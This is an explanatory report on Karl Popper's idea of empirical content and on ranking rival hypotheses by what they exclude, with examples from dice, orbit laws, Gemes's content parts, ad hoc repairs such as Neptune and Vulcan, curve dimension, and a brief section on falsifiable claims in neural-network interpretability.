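# Empirical content and how to rank rival hypotheses by what they exclude

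## What it means for a hypothesis to exclude something

The empirical content of a hypothesis is the class of possible observations that would contradict it. Philosophers of science use it to compare how much rival hypotheses tell us about the world, whether or not anyone knows which is true. A forecast of exactly 12 millimetres of rain in Vienna next Tuesday has more empirical content than a forecast of rain somewhere in Europe this year, which almost nothing that could happen would contradict. Someone with good reason to believe the Vienna forecast would also know much more about the weather, because it rules out almost every other possibility for that day's rainfall.

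The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who published it in German in 1934. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the English version he helped translate, Popper (1959) wrote that people call the laws of nature "laws" because "the more they prohibit the more they say." He thought the idea was one of the two most important logical tools in the book, and he was touchy about getting credit for it. When the logician Rudolf Carnap attributed it to Wittgenstein in 1942, Popper wrote to ask for the reference, and Carnap replied that he had misremembered and had been thinking of a passage by Popper.

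### One roll of a die

Suppose someone rolls an ordinary die once. The six possible results make up the outcome space, the declared set of possible results over which one compares hypotheses. The hypothesis "the result is even" excludes 1, 3 and 5. The hypothesis "it is 2 or 4" excludes 1, 3, 5 and 6. Throughout this report, a hypothesis excludes an outcome when the two logically conflict, so that the hypothesis cannot be true if the outcome occurs. Popper preferred the words "forbid" and "prohibit", which mean the same thing.

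For a die roll, the hypothesis "it is 2 or 4" excludes everything that "the result is even" excludes, and also excludes 6. Hypotheses can be ranked by content when their exclusions nest in this way. Neither of these two hypotheses predicts which of the outcomes it permits will occur. Popper held that scientific theories, too, only rule out certain events and make no claim about the rest.

For one roll of a six-sided die, the hypothesis "the result is a whole number from 1 to 6" excludes no outcomes, while "the result is both even and odd" excludes all six.

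The die is an easy case because anyone can list every possible outcome. A law of nature covers every place and time, and no such list exists for it. Popper therefore had to state in general terms what kind of thing a law excludes.

### Basic statements and potential falsifiers

His answer was the basic statement, a singular statement that a particular observable event occurs at a particular place and time. An example is "There is a raven in the region *k*", where *k* stands for a definite stretch of space and time.

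Popper imposed two logical conditions on such statements. They must be able to contradict a universal law, since that is their purpose, and none of them may follow from a universal law alone. "All swans are white" does not imply that any swans exist. It does not contradict "All swans are black"; together the two imply only that there are no swans. For a given place *k*, "All swans are white" does imply "if there is a swan at *k*, there is a white swan at *k*", which is true of every place without a swan. Without the second condition, conditionals like this could count as test results, and nearly all of space would verify both "All swans are white" and "All swans are black".

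The negation of a basic statement is therefore never a basic statement, so "there is no raven at *k*" is not one. A basic statement can still include a negative. Joining "there is a pointer at *k*" to "there is no pointer in motion at *k*" gives "there is a pointer at rest at *k*", which reports an event. Laboratory refutations also combine a positive statement with a negative one. If a theory and some starting conditions *r* together yield a prediction *p*, the statement that would refute the theory is "*r*, and not *p*".

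The event must also be observable. Popper did not define the word, but he explained that an observable event might just as well be called one "involving position and movement of macroscopic physical bodies". He did not think basic statements were certain, because even "here is a glass of water" uses general words, and no single experience settles whether they apply. He argued that scientists accept a basic statement by agreement, much as a jury agrees on a verdict, under rules and subject to revision.

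A potential falsifier of a hypothesis is a basic statement that the hypothesis forbids, so accepting it would refute the hypothesis. The class of potential falsifiers contains every logically possible report that conflicts with the hypothesis, including those that nobody will ever have reason to make. Whether scientists should give up a theory is a separate question. Popper held that a few stray reports are not enough and asked for a reproducible effect. Disputes over when to abandon a theory do not change its content, which depends on logic and on which statements count as basic.

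Popper represented all possible basic statements as the area of a circle. Each kind of event, such as the upsetting of a glass of water, is a very narrow sector. Each possible occasion on which a glass tips over lies somewhere along that sector, and occurrences at the same place and time lie at the same distance from the centre. A law of nature refers to no particular place or date, so it forbids whole sectors. A theory that forbids at least one sector is falsifiable. The more a theory forbids, the more ways experience can contradict it. If a theory permitted only a sliver of the circle, and that sliver held exactly the kinds of event that do occur, the theory would describe our world as precisely as a theory can.

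Popper pointed out a flaw in this picture when he drew it. Its sectors have widths that can be measured, but every falsifiable law has infinitely many potential falsifiers, and it is not obvious what it means for one law to have more of them than another.

It is reliable at its two extremes. A tautology, a statement true by its logical form alone, forbids nothing. Popper's example is "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which no weather could contradict. A contradiction forbids the entire circle, and the reason is a short piece of logic:

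1. Suppose someone asserts both *p* and not-*p*.
2. From *p* it follows that "*p* or *q*" is true, for any statement *q* whatever.
3. Not-*p* removes the first half of "*p* or *q*", so *q* follows.

Since *q* was arbitrary, a contradiction entails everything, including the negation of every basic statement, so it conflicts with every basic statement. Popper assigned the tautology a degree of falsifiability of 0 and the contradiction, by an arbitrary choice of scale, a degree of 1, and he placed all empirical hypotheses strictly between them. A degree of 1 is undesirable because a theory from which everything follows does not single out any statement, and Popper called such a theory uninformative. Any advice to prefer the hypothesis that excludes more therefore applies only to consistent hypotheses.

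### Three kinds of content

So far "content" has meant conflict with observations. Hypotheses also conflict with each other, and they have consequences, many of which nobody could observe. Popper gave each of these its own notion:

- The **empirical content** of a hypothesis is the class of its potential falsifiers, that is, of all basic statements incompatible with it.
- The **logical content** of a hypothesis is the class of all non-tautological statements that follow from it.
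- The **informative content** of a hypothesis is the class of all statements, of whatever kind, that are incompatible with it.

The first two definitions are in the 1959 book. In his intellectual autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper (1974) set out the third and treated empirical content as a special case of it. He admitted that some people found the definition of informative content absurd, and it does sound odd to say that a theory's content consists of everything the theory denies.

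His defence was that informative and logical content match one to one. If a statement *s* follows from a hypothesis *h*, then *h* and not-*s* cannot both be true, so not-*s* belongs to the informative content of *h*. Conversely, if *s* is incompatible with *h*, then not-*s* follows from *h*. Negation thus pairs each member of one class with a member of the other. The pairing is exact only if informative content excludes self-contradictions, just as logical content excludes tautologies, and logically equivalent statements count as one.

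We can check this by counting statements about the die roll. Each statement amounts to a set of permitted outcomes, and six outcomes have 2⁶ = 64 such sets. "Even" permits 2, 4 and 6. A statement follows from "even" if it permits at least those three outcomes. It can permit or exclude each of 1, 3 and 5, so there are eight such statements, or seven without the tautology. A statement conflicts with "even" if it permits only outcomes among 1, 3 and 5, which again gives eight, or seven without the contradiction. Each statement that follows from "even" has a negation that conflicts with "even". For example, "it is not 5" follows from "even", so "it is 5" conflicts with it.

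| Hypothesis | Outcomes excluded | Statements that follow | Statements that conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a whole number from 1 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It is even | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| It is 2 or 4 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| It is 4 | 5 | 31 | 31 |
| It is both even and odd | 6 | 63 | 63 |

If we treat the six single outcomes as basic statements, the second column gives the size of each hypothesis's empirical content, and the last two give the sizes of its logical and informative content. A hypothesis that excludes *n* outcomes has 2ⁿ − 1 statements in its logical content and the same number in its informative content.

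Outside games of chance, we can't count the statements a hypothesis excludes, but each one still pairs with a consequence of the hypothesis, namely that the excluded statement is false. Newton's theory of gravitation and Einstein's are incompatible, so each belongs to the informative content of the other, along with rivals that nobody has thought of yet. "Einstein's theory is false" therefore follows from Newton's theory, though Newton could not have known it. Neither theory is part of the other's empirical content, because a theory of gravitation is not a report of an event at a place and time.

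Popper expected comparisons of logical content and of empirical content to agree when the hypotheses are fully testable. They differ when a hypothesis has an untestable component. His standard example of such a component is the purely existential claim, a claim that something exists with no indication of where or when. No basic statement contradicts "There are white ravens", for example. A report of a black raven or of a field without ravens doesn't contradict it, because a white raven may be somewhere else or may have lived a thousand years ago. Only a universal statement, such as "all ravens are black", conflicts with it. Like a tautology, the existential claim therefore has no empirical content.

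The logical content of "there are white ravens" is not empty, since it implies "there are ravens", which is not a tautology. Its informative content includes "all ravens are black", which it contradicts. So adding "and there are white ravens" to a theory about something else gives the theory new consequences but no new potential falsifiers.

A fair objection is that chemists did predict that elements of certain atomic numbers exist, and nobody would call those predictions untestable. Popper replied with the example of element 72, hafnium. He said that all attempts to find it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. People could test the existential claim only in combination with that theory. In a later note, Popper conceded that an existential statement, though it has no empirical content in isolation, can add to the empirical content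 of a larger system. The classification is therefore less clear-cut than the bare definition suggests, because it depends on how much theory one counts as part of the hypothesis.

### Why Popper wanted high content

A theory that permits very little is easy to refute if it is false, so we learn something when it survives testing, whereas a theory that permits nearly everything would have survived anyway. Popper therefore wanted scientists to look for theories with as much empirical content as possible and then try hard to refute them. He called the report on how a theory has fared so far its corroboration, and insisted that the severity of the tests counts for more than the number of favourable cases. For example, he judged the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the electron's charge, stated to about one part in a thousand, to be better corroborated than "all crows are black", even though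 sightings of black crows far outnumber measurements of the charge. Palmists make predictions so cautious that their success earns no credit. High content is no sign that a hypothesis is true, since one that forbids a great deal can still turn out false at the first test.

The policy looks awkward because the more a hypothesis excludes, the less probable it is. Popper accepted this and used a die to argue that we should not aim for probability. "Six will turn up" has a probability of 1/6, and "six will not turn up" has a probability of 5/6. If we learn that the result is even, the first probability rises to 1/3 and the second falls to 2/3. The evidence supports "six" and undermines "not six", but "not six" is still twice as probable. Anyone who ranks the two by probability will therefore say that the evidence favours the hypothesis it undermined. Popper concluded that degree of corroboration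 cannot be a probability, and he accused Carnap, who had identified the two, of contradicting himself. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied that the complaint was purely verbal and that Carnap had anticipated it. That may be right about Carnap, but the arithmetic still shows that being probable is different from having gained support from the evidence.

### Neural networks, circuits and interventions

Popper's examples came mostly from physics. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have since borrowed his standard of falsifiability. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations of how such networks work, cites Popper and lists falsifiability among the virtues of a good explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports calls for claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. Applying the standard requires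 a few facts about the object being explained.

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum to produce its activation. One common function replaces negative sums with zero. With that function, a unit whose weights are 2 and −3 has an activation of 2 when it receives 1 and 0. When it receives 1 and 1, the sum is −1, so the activation is 0. Training adjusts the weights. They ordinarily stay fixed when the network is used, while the activations change with every input. As Barez and colleagues put it, developers specify how a network learns, not what it learns. Developers can read every number inside the network and still not know what the numbers do.

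Researchers can study a network purely through its inputs and outputs, but two networks may agree on every input anyone has tried and still compute their answers differently. A mechanistic explanation accounts for that difference by specifying which algorithm a network runs and which internal parts carry out each step. The explanation is often a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. A well-known circuit in language models consists of two attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Together they help the model pick up a pattern from earlier in the text and continue it. The parts of a circuit may also be larger or more abstract than single units, partly because a single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

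Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network does, as measured by a stated test. For a circuit, the test may be whether the circuit recovers the whole network's performance on a chosen set of inputs.

In an intervention, researchers set some of a network's internal values by hand and record how the output changes. The most common kind is activation patching, which *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes as replacing activations with ones saved from a different input. The experimenter runs the network on one input and stores its activations, then runs it on a second input, swapping in the stored values at one chosen place. The later layers then compute from the patched values, a step that *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives in pseudocode. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first input, the chosen place carries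 information that affects the answer.

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites a warning from Heimersheim and Nanda that patching gives evidence of a causal contribution in one particular set-up, not a full account of the algorithm. Other routes through the network may contribute to the same behaviour, and an experiment on one place might not reveal them. A hypothesis can still exclude such a limited finding, because the result of an intervention is an observable event in a particular run of a particular network, and a report of it can serve as a basic statement. For example, the claim that a certain unit plays no part in a behaviour excludes every report that changing that unit alone changed the behaviour.

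## Ranking by inclusion

Counting excluded outcomes works for a die roll, but it fails for laws of nature, which have infinitely many potential falsifiers. "All swans are white" conflicts with the report of a black swan at a given place, and also with every report that adds another event to it, such as "there is a black swan here and rain over there".

Although infinite classes can differ in size, no law has a larger infinity of potential falsifiers than another. Two classes are the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. A statement is a finite string of symbols, so someone with unlimited time could write out every statement of a language in a numbered list. Any infinite class of statements can therefore be paired off with the whole numbers. Popper, citing a proof by the logician Alfred Tarski, concluded that counting potential falsifiers would rank all theories equally,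 including "all birds are white" and "all swans are white", although a black crow refutes only the claim about birds.

The claim about birds is stronger because it forbids everything that the claim about swans forbids, and black crows besides. Popper turned this observation into a definition. Write F(x) for the class of potential falsifiers of a hypothesis x. Then:

1. x is more falsifiable than y if F(x) contains all of F(y) and something more.
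2. x and y are equally falsifiable if F(x) and F(y) are the same class.
3. x and y are non-comparable if neither F(x) nor F(y) contains all of the other.

Popper called the inclusion ranking "comparison by the subclass relation". Universal laws that differ in rank always differ by more than a few cases. For example, a law that names no place or date and permits a black crow in one field permits black crows everywhere, so a stronger law that forbids black crows has infinitely many extra falsifiers.

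### Four laws about orbits

Popper illustrated the ranking with four conceivable laws of astronomy:

- All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles.
- All planets move in circles.
- All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses.
- All planets move in ellipses.

A circle is a special case of an ellipse, and planets are only some of the heavenly bodies. If all heavenly bodies move in circles, then all planets move in circles, all heavenly bodies move in ellipses, and all planets move in ellipses. Either of the first two conclusions also entails the third. No other entailments hold between these four laws.

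To show the effect on content, the table lists four hypothetical discoveries about a planet or a comet with a closed orbit, and which laws forbid each one.

| Discovery | All bodies, circles | Planets, circles | All bodies, ellipses | Planets, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planet's orbit is egg-shaped | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| A planet's orbit is a long ellipse | forbids | forbids | permits | permits |
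| A comet's orbit is egg-shaped | forbids | permits | forbids | permits |
| A comet's orbit is a long ellipse | forbids | permits | permits | permits |

A law can gain content by covering more things, as when "heavenly bodies" replaces "planets". Popper called this greater universality. A law can also gain content through greater precision, by allowing fewer possibilities for the things it covers, as when "circles" replaces "ellipses". Popper generalized both notions by treating any universal law as having the form "whatever is A is B". Making A easier to satisfy raises the law's universality, and making B harder to satisfy raises its precision. If one law is at least as universal and at least as precise as another, it entails the other.

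Inclusion cannot rank two laws when one is more universal and the other more precise, as with "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses" and "all planets move in circles". A planet on a long elliptical path would refute only the circle law, while a comet on an egg-shaped path would refute only the ellipse law. Neither law's falsifiers contain the other's, so the two are non-comparable.

Each of the two laws forbids two of the four discoveries, but "non-comparable" should not be read as "equal", because the count depends on how we happened to divide the possibilities into rows. If we add moons as a separate category, the ellipse law for all bodies also forbids an egg-shaped moon orbit, so it forbids three discoveries and the circle law for planets forbids two. If we instead split long ellipses into moderately long and very long ones, the circle law forbids three and the ellipse law two.

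A precise law is also of little use without precise instruments. Popper pointed out that no experiment can yet decide between two theories whose predictions differ by less than the measurement error. For example, the Earth's orbit is so nearly circular that rough observations of it would not distinguish a circle law from an ellipse law. So anyone who wants theories with high content also has a reason to want better measurements.

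### What the ranking looks like

A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked is a partial order. We can picture this one as a network of paths leading down from contradictions, which forbid everything, to tautologies, which forbid nothing. The circle law for all bodies lies above the ellipse law for planets. One path between them runs through the circle law for planets and another through the ellipse law for all bodies.

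Along any single path, we can assign the hypotheses numbers that give the right order, such as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, but 0.9, 0.89 and 0.01 would give the same order. Popper thought such numbers were arbitrary, and that numbering every statement at once would rank pairs that inclusion leaves unranked. A numerical measure of content has to use something besides inclusion.

We can also use the order to compare some probabilities. If one hypothesis entails another, the second is true in every situation where the first is true, and perhaps in others, so it can't be less probable. Popper used the term "logical probability" for the probability a statement has because of its logical form, and distinguished it from the frequencies that statisticians study. As we move down a path, hypotheses forbid less, so their content falls and their logical probability rises, until we reach the tautology, which has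 a probability of 1.

New evidence does not change this order. If hypothesis *h* entails *k*, then *h* is no more probable than *k* given any evidence *e*. Whatever astronomers observe, "planets move in circles" will never be more probable than "planets move in ellipses". Someone who always chose the most probable hypothesis would therefore never have a reason to move up a path, and would do best to assert only tautologies.

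The economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote a treatise on probability in 1921, accepted that a generalisation becomes less probable as it covers more cases or its claim about them gets stronger. He also held that varied evidence raises a generalisation's probability. Popper saw a tension here, because the laws with the most varied instances are usually the most universal ones, which start out with the lowest probability. Both claims can be true, since varied evidence can raise a probability that started low, but someone deciding which hypothesis to propose has to weigh a high initial probability against the prospect of varied evidence.

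### Preferring the hypothesis with more content

Popper's advice to look for theories with high content applies before any test. An astronomer who followed it in choosing among the orbit laws would begin with the false hypothesis that all heavenly bodies move in circles.

Popper didn't regard that as a drawback. The astronomer Johannes Kepler started with a circle hypothesis and refuted it, and Popper called this refutation Kepler's "first real success". Observations could contradict the circle hypothesis fairly easily, so Kepler found out he was wrong and could move on. Popper suspected that Kepler might have made no progress from a vaguer starting point.

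So the preference rule helps scientists decide which hypothesis to try first, but they also need corroboration to decide which one to keep. Popper wanted them to choose the theory that had survived the severest tests so far and could still be tested most rigorously.

In 1924, Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed a theory of atoms and radiation that shows why content alone is not enough. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, following Popper, cites it in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* as a theory that went beyond its predecessors but failed in all its new predictions. Lakatos therefore distinguished excess content from corroborated excess content, and required both before calling a change of theory progress.

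Even with corroboration added, the rule can be too strict. In *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method*, Nicholas Maxwell (1972) argued that scientists sometimes do well to take up a new theory with much less content than the old one, because it solves a theoretical problem the old one could not and may grow into something stronger. He did not think this defeated the rule, because the preference for content could be a long-term strategy, and a sound long-term strategy in chess or war also calls for moves that look bad in the short term.

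Maxwell's more serious complaint was that Popper had given no reason to expect the strategy to work. If the aim of science is just to follow Popper's rules, following them achieves the aim trivially, and we still don't know why we should value the resulting theories. If the aim is something more, such as successfully predicting new phenomena, someone has to show that preferring high content serves it better than other policies. High content does let us eliminate false theories quickly, but that only helps if some of the bold hypotheses people propose are good ones, which the ranking can't guarantee. Maxwell suggested making the search for explanations a basic aim of science. Explanation also matters for the best-known objection to ranking by content.

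### Joining on an unrelated claim

The hypothesis that planets move in ellipses can be combined with the claim that all swans are white. The conjunction forbids everything the ellipse hypothesis forbids, and it also forbids black swans. It therefore has more content by inclusion and ranks higher under the preference rule. The same happens when any testable claim is added whose falsifiers the original hypothesis does not already forbid, so a person can raise the ranking of a theory of planetary motion without knowing any astronomy.

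Philosophers call this tacking by conjunction. On the simplest account of evidence, hypothetico-deductivism, corroboration doesn't solve the problem, because an observation confirms any hypothesis that implies it. The conjunction implies that Mars moves in an ellipse, so observing that it does confirms the whole conjunction, including the claim that swans are white, even though nobody has tested that claim by looking at planets. Ken Gemes (1998), in *Hypothetico-Deductivism*, reported that this and similar problems had led the philosopher John Earman to call the account "very nearly a dead horse".

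Popper gave part of a reply in a 1972 addendum, where he remarked that content is relative to the problem under discussion. He did not develop the point there, but we can apply it to the swans. If the problem is how planets move, a claim about swans rules out no possible answer, so the conjunction only ties with the plain ellipse hypothesis. To rank it lower, we need a further rule against idle additions, such as Popper's advice to use as few auxiliary hypotheses as possible.

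When we measure content relative to a problem, a law may get no credit for the extra universality that Popper prized, as the four orbit laws show. If the problem is how planets move, "all heavenly bodies move in circles" ties with "all planets move in circles", because comets are off the topic. We can rank the broader law higher by widening the problem to include comets, but then someone could ask to widen it further to include swans. We therefore need some judgement from outside the ranking about which questions belong together.

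Another reply is to demand that any addition to a hypothesis be independently testable. This doesn't rule out adding the claim about swans, because anyone can test it by looking at swans. It does rule out untestable additions such as "and there are white ravens somewhere", but those never raised a hypothesis's rank by inclusion anyway. A stricter demand would be that each part of a hypothesis gets credit only from tests that could refute that part. This sounds right, but it is hard to say what the parts of a hypothesis are, because logic lets us divide one up in many ways.

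### Gemes on the parts of a hypothesis

Gemes illustrated the difficulty with a theory made of two sentences, "The nothing nothings" and "If the nothing nothings, then Sydney has a harbour bridge." The first is a phrase of Martin Heidegger's that the logical positivists used as an example of nonsense. Together the sentences imply that Sydney has a harbour bridge, though neither does alone, so Heidegger's phrase appears to help predict something anyone can check.

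Gerhard Schurz had tried to detect such unneeded conjuncts by testing each deduction for relevance. Suppose we deduce that Mars moves in an ellipse from "planets move in ellipses and swans are white". The deduction would still be valid if we replaced "white" with "green" or any other such predicate. On Schurz's approach, this shows that the part about swans is irrelevant, so the observation does not confirm the conjunction.

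Gemes thought the general strategy was right but the details needed work. Schurz also wanted a black raven to confirm "all ravens are black", and he suggested an extra principle to ensure that it did. When Gemes added that principle to the definition, he found that the same evidence could confirm both "all ravens are black" and its negation. Earlier attempts had done no better. In *Hypothetico-Deductivism, Content, and The Natural Axiomatization of Theories*, Gemes (1993) recalled that some formal versions of hypothetico-deductivism implied that a white raven confirms "all ravens are black".

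His own solution was to stop treating every consequence of a hypothesis as part of its content. On his definition, a statement α is a content part of β if it meets three conditions:

1. Neither α nor β is a logical truth or a contradiction.
2. α follows from β.
3. Every relevant way for α to be true can be extended to a relevant way for β to be true.

A "relevant way" assigns true or false to exactly those simple statements that bear on the matter. Let β be "all planets move in ellipses", and treat "Mars moves in an ellipse", "Venus moves in an ellipse" and so on as simple statements. "Mars moves in an ellipse" can be true in only one relevant way, and adding that Venus and the rest do the same makes β true, so the statement about Mars is a content part of β. "Mars moves in an ellipse or this swan is white" also follows from β, but one way for it to be true is that Mars does not move in an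 ellipse and the swan is white. No addition to that could make β true, so the disjunction is a consequence of β but not a content part.

Gemes then required that we write a theory in a natural form before deciding what the evidence supports. In a natural form, every axiom is a content part of the theory, and no content part of any axiom follows from the remaining axioms. Evidence confirms an axiom only if no natural form of the theory lets us derive the evidence without that axiom. The natural form of the theory about Sydney consists of "The nothing nothings" and "Sydney has a harbour bridge". We can delete Heidegger's phrase without losing any prediction. Likewise, we can derive the orbit of Mars from the ellipse axiom alone, so observations of Mars don't confirm the axiom about swans or the conjunction as a whole. Gemes also used content parts to repair a rival account of natural axioms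 by John Watkins, which had counterexamples without them.

Gemes's definition only partly solves the problem of tacking. "All swans are white" is a content part of "planets move in ellipses and all swans are white", and the conjunction still forbids more than either claim alone, so it still ranks higher by inclusion. The definition does stop astronomical observations from counting in favour of the claim about swans. That is enough to preserve the pairing of content with corroboration, because the conjunction has more content but part of it remains untested. If ornithologists then tested the claim about swans and it survived, both parts would be corroborated. The conjunction would then be a longer list of well-tested claims with no explanation linking planets to swans, and neither content nor corroboration measures whether such an explanation exists.

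Followers of Popper have resisted the narrower notion of content. In *Logical Content and Its Malcontents*, David Miller (2023) defended the view that a hypothesis asserts everything that follows from it, including disjunctions. He observed that in classical logic "*h* or *k*" is equivalent to "if not *k*, then *h*". Someone who asserts *h* without qualification asserts it for every circumstance, including those in which *k* is false, and Miller saw no reason to exclude that special case from what they asserted. Critics say that "snow is white" and "Charlemagne was Holy Roman Emperor" obviously share no content, whereas on Miller's view they share their disjunction. He replied that such intuitions are often just prejudices.

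Miller's argument shows that, in one reasonable sense of "assert", we assert every consequence of what we say. We still need a narrower sense to identify which parts of a hypothesis a test has checked. Gemes made a similar point about partial truth. If a statement is partly true whenever it has a true consequence, then almost every statement is partly true. "Vienna is in Norway and Sydney is in Chile" would be partly true because it implies "Vienna is in Norway or Vienna is in Austria".

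Miller's better objection is that most theories of partial truth built on such restrictions don't account for their dependence on language. Gemes's definition seems vulnerable to this objection because it relies on a list of simple statements, and a different vocabulary may give a different list.

Gemes made hypothetico-deductive confirmation precise but was not satisfied with it. Finding that one planet moves in an ellipse removes one potential falsifier of "all planets move in ellipses", but on this account it does not support the claim that any other planet does. Gemes regarded this as a basic flaw and noted that Popper's corroboration has the same feature. Popper would have agreed that it does but denied that this was a flaw, because he rejected the idea that evidence can make untested predictions more probable.

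### Ad hoc repairs

Tacking adds content that is irrelevant to the problem. Scientists who want to save a refuted theory are tempted to do the opposite and remove content until the theory agrees with the evidence. After the discovery of black swans in Australia, someone could retreat from "all swans are white" to "all swans outside Australia are white". The new claim forbids less, so inclusion ranks it lower. Popper held that scientists should accept an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable. He allowed harmless exceptions, such as attributing a single unrepeatable measurement to error.

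Real repairs that add nothing testable are surprisingly hard to find. Popper's example was the hypothesis that moving bodies contract in the direction of motion, which physicists introduced to explain why the Michelson–Morley experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. He wrote that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. Adolf Grünbaum showed that it did, and Popper conceded the mistake in a later note but maintained that the hypothesis was less testable than special relativity.

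John Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, found the same problem with the most notorious case, the Ptolemaic epicycle. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but it sometimes slows, stops and moves backwards for a while before resuming its course. This would not happen if Mars travelled steadily round the Earth on a single circle, so Ptolemaic astronomers placed it on a smaller circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round the Earth on a larger one. With a suitable size and speed, the epicycle produces the backward motion and, according to the usual story, does nothing else.

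Worrall pointed out that the epicycle also brings Mars closest to the Earth in the middle of its backward motion. If planets look brighter when they are closer, Mars should be brightest then, and it is. So the epicycle correctly predicts the brightness, though it was not designed to. In Copernicus's theory, the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun, and the Earth periodically overtakes Mars. This accounts for both the apparent backward motion and the brightness without any adjustable circle. Worrall held that both phenomena support Copernicus's system, but only the brightness supports Ptolemy's.

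This way of giving credit helps with an old objection. As Lakatos recounts, John Stuart Mill and later Keynes could not see why evidence should count for more if a theory predicted it than if people already knew it, since the logical relation between theory and evidence is the same. On Worrall's account, the credit depends on whether someone used the evidence to set an adjustable part of the theory, not on when the evidence became known. Astronomers used the backward motion to set the size and speed of the epicycle, so the epicycle was guaranteed to agree with that motion.

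Worrall's example of a repair that adds almost nothing comes from Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that a giant comet had repeatedly passed close to the Earth in ancient times and caused catastrophes such as the parting of the Red Sea. Other cultures that kept records should have noticed, but several had recorded nothing of the kind. Velikovsky proposed that the trauma of the events had caused collective amnesia in these cultures. He identified the cultures with amnesia by their lack of suitable records, so the records could not test the amnesia claim.

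The discovery of Neptune began with a repair too. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws and the seven known planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each assumed that Newton was right and worked backwards from the errors to the mass and orbit of an unseen eighth planet that would cause them. They used the anomalous data to construct a hypothesis that would remove the anomaly, but the hypothesis also implied that a planet would be visible in a particular region of the sky, and observers found it there.

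Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury, whose orbit also departed from the calculations, and inferred that a planet, called Vulcan, lay even closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it during eclipses and found nothing. Before anyone looked, the two proposals were equally legitimate, since each went beyond the data that prompted it and added a prediction that could count against Newtonian astronomy if it failed.

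Popper would have said that the Neptune repair increased content, but ranking by inclusion doesn't support this, because the old system excluded an eighth planet and the new one included one. Worrall instead asked whether a repair makes new predictions that turn out to be correct, not counting the data used to construct it. By that standard the Neptune repair succeeds and the Vulcan repair fails, but nobody could have known this before astronomers searched for the two planets with telescopes.

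## Ranking by free parameters and by numerical measures

Inclusion leaves many pairs of hypotheses unranked, including some that scientists want to compare. Suppose one astronomer thinks a comet moves in a circle and another thinks it moves in a parabola, the open curve that a thrown ball roughly follows. No circle is a parabola, so each hypothesis excludes paths that the other allows, and the two are non-comparable. Yet the circle looks like the bolder guess. Popper tried to explain why by asking how many observations it takes to refute each hypothesis.

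### The dimension of a theory

Popper proposed ranking theories by the length of the shortest report that could refute them. Such a report includes the starting conditions as well as the failed prediction, so only a long report can refute a theory that needs many measurements before it predicts anything. The physicist Philipp Frank had pointed out that very general principles, such as the conservation of energy, tend to become empty unless a few measurements are enough to fix the state of the system.

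To measure a statement's length we need a unit, and language has no natural one. We can split "there is a glass of water at *k*" into "there is a glass containing a fluid at *k*" and "there is water at *k*", and we can keep splitting for as long as we can coin new words. Popper therefore gave up on absolutely simple statements and used a convention instead. We choose a template with blanks, such as "at time … the comet was at position …", and count every statement made by filling in the blanks as relatively atomic, meaning that we treat it as simple for the comparison. These statements, and all those we can build by joining them with "and", make up a field.

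A theory has dimension *d* relative to a field if no set of *d* relatively atomic statements can refute it, but some set of *d* + 1 can.

For the path of a comet, each relatively atomic statement is a point on a chart. The equation of a circle, x² + y² + ax + by + c = 0, has three free parameters, and three points are normally enough to fix them. Suppose astronomers see the comet at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The only circle through all three points has radius 1 and is centred on the origin. A fourth sighting at (0, −1) would fit this circle, while one at (0, −2) would refute the circle hypothesis. The sighting at (0, −2) would not refute the parabola or ellipse hypotheses, because two parabolas and many ellipses pass through that point and the first three.

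| Path | Points that single out one curve (dimension) | Points needed to refute |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 3 |
| Circle | 3 | 4 |
| Parabola | 4 | 5 |
| Ellipse | 5 | 6 |

The circle hypothesis therefore ranks above the parabola hypothesis, although the two cannot be ranked by inclusion. Popper argued that rankings by dimension and by inclusion never contradict each other, because a class of curves has at least as high a dimension as any class it contains. However, inclusion can rank some hypotheses that have the same dimension. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" and "all planets move in circles" both have dimension 3, since four sightings of a single body can refute either, but the first ranks higher by inclusion. Popper held that inclusion should decide such cases.

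The count also depends on what we hold fixed. If we already accept that the comet passed through a particular point, three further sightings can refute the circle hypothesis instead of four. We then know more about this comet, but the theory has not improved. Popper called this a material reduction of the dimension, as opposed to a formal reduction, which restricts the shape of the curve, as when we go from ellipses to circles.

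We have to know what the graph represents to tell the two apart. One of Popper's examples is a logarithmic curve that relates atmospheric pressure to height above sea level. The curve may have just one adjustable number when treated as a law, but it has several more when treated as a shape that could lie anywhere on the page at any angle. The smaller count is the right one for the law, because pressure and height are different quantities and it would make no sense to rotate the graph.

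Popper thought that dimension explained why scientists like simple laws. Suppose twenty measurements fall on a straight line. Infinitely many wavy curves also pass through those points, so preferring the line needs a reason. The mathematician Hermann Weyl considered the answer that so many points would hardly fall on a line by accident, but rejected it because we could say the same of any other curve that passes through them. Popper replied that the measurements could have refuted the line. Some straight line passes through any two points, so each of the other eighteen measurements was a chance to refute it. A formula with twenty adjustable numbers can be made to pass through any twenty points, so the same measurements could not have refuted it.

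### Where counting parameters misleads

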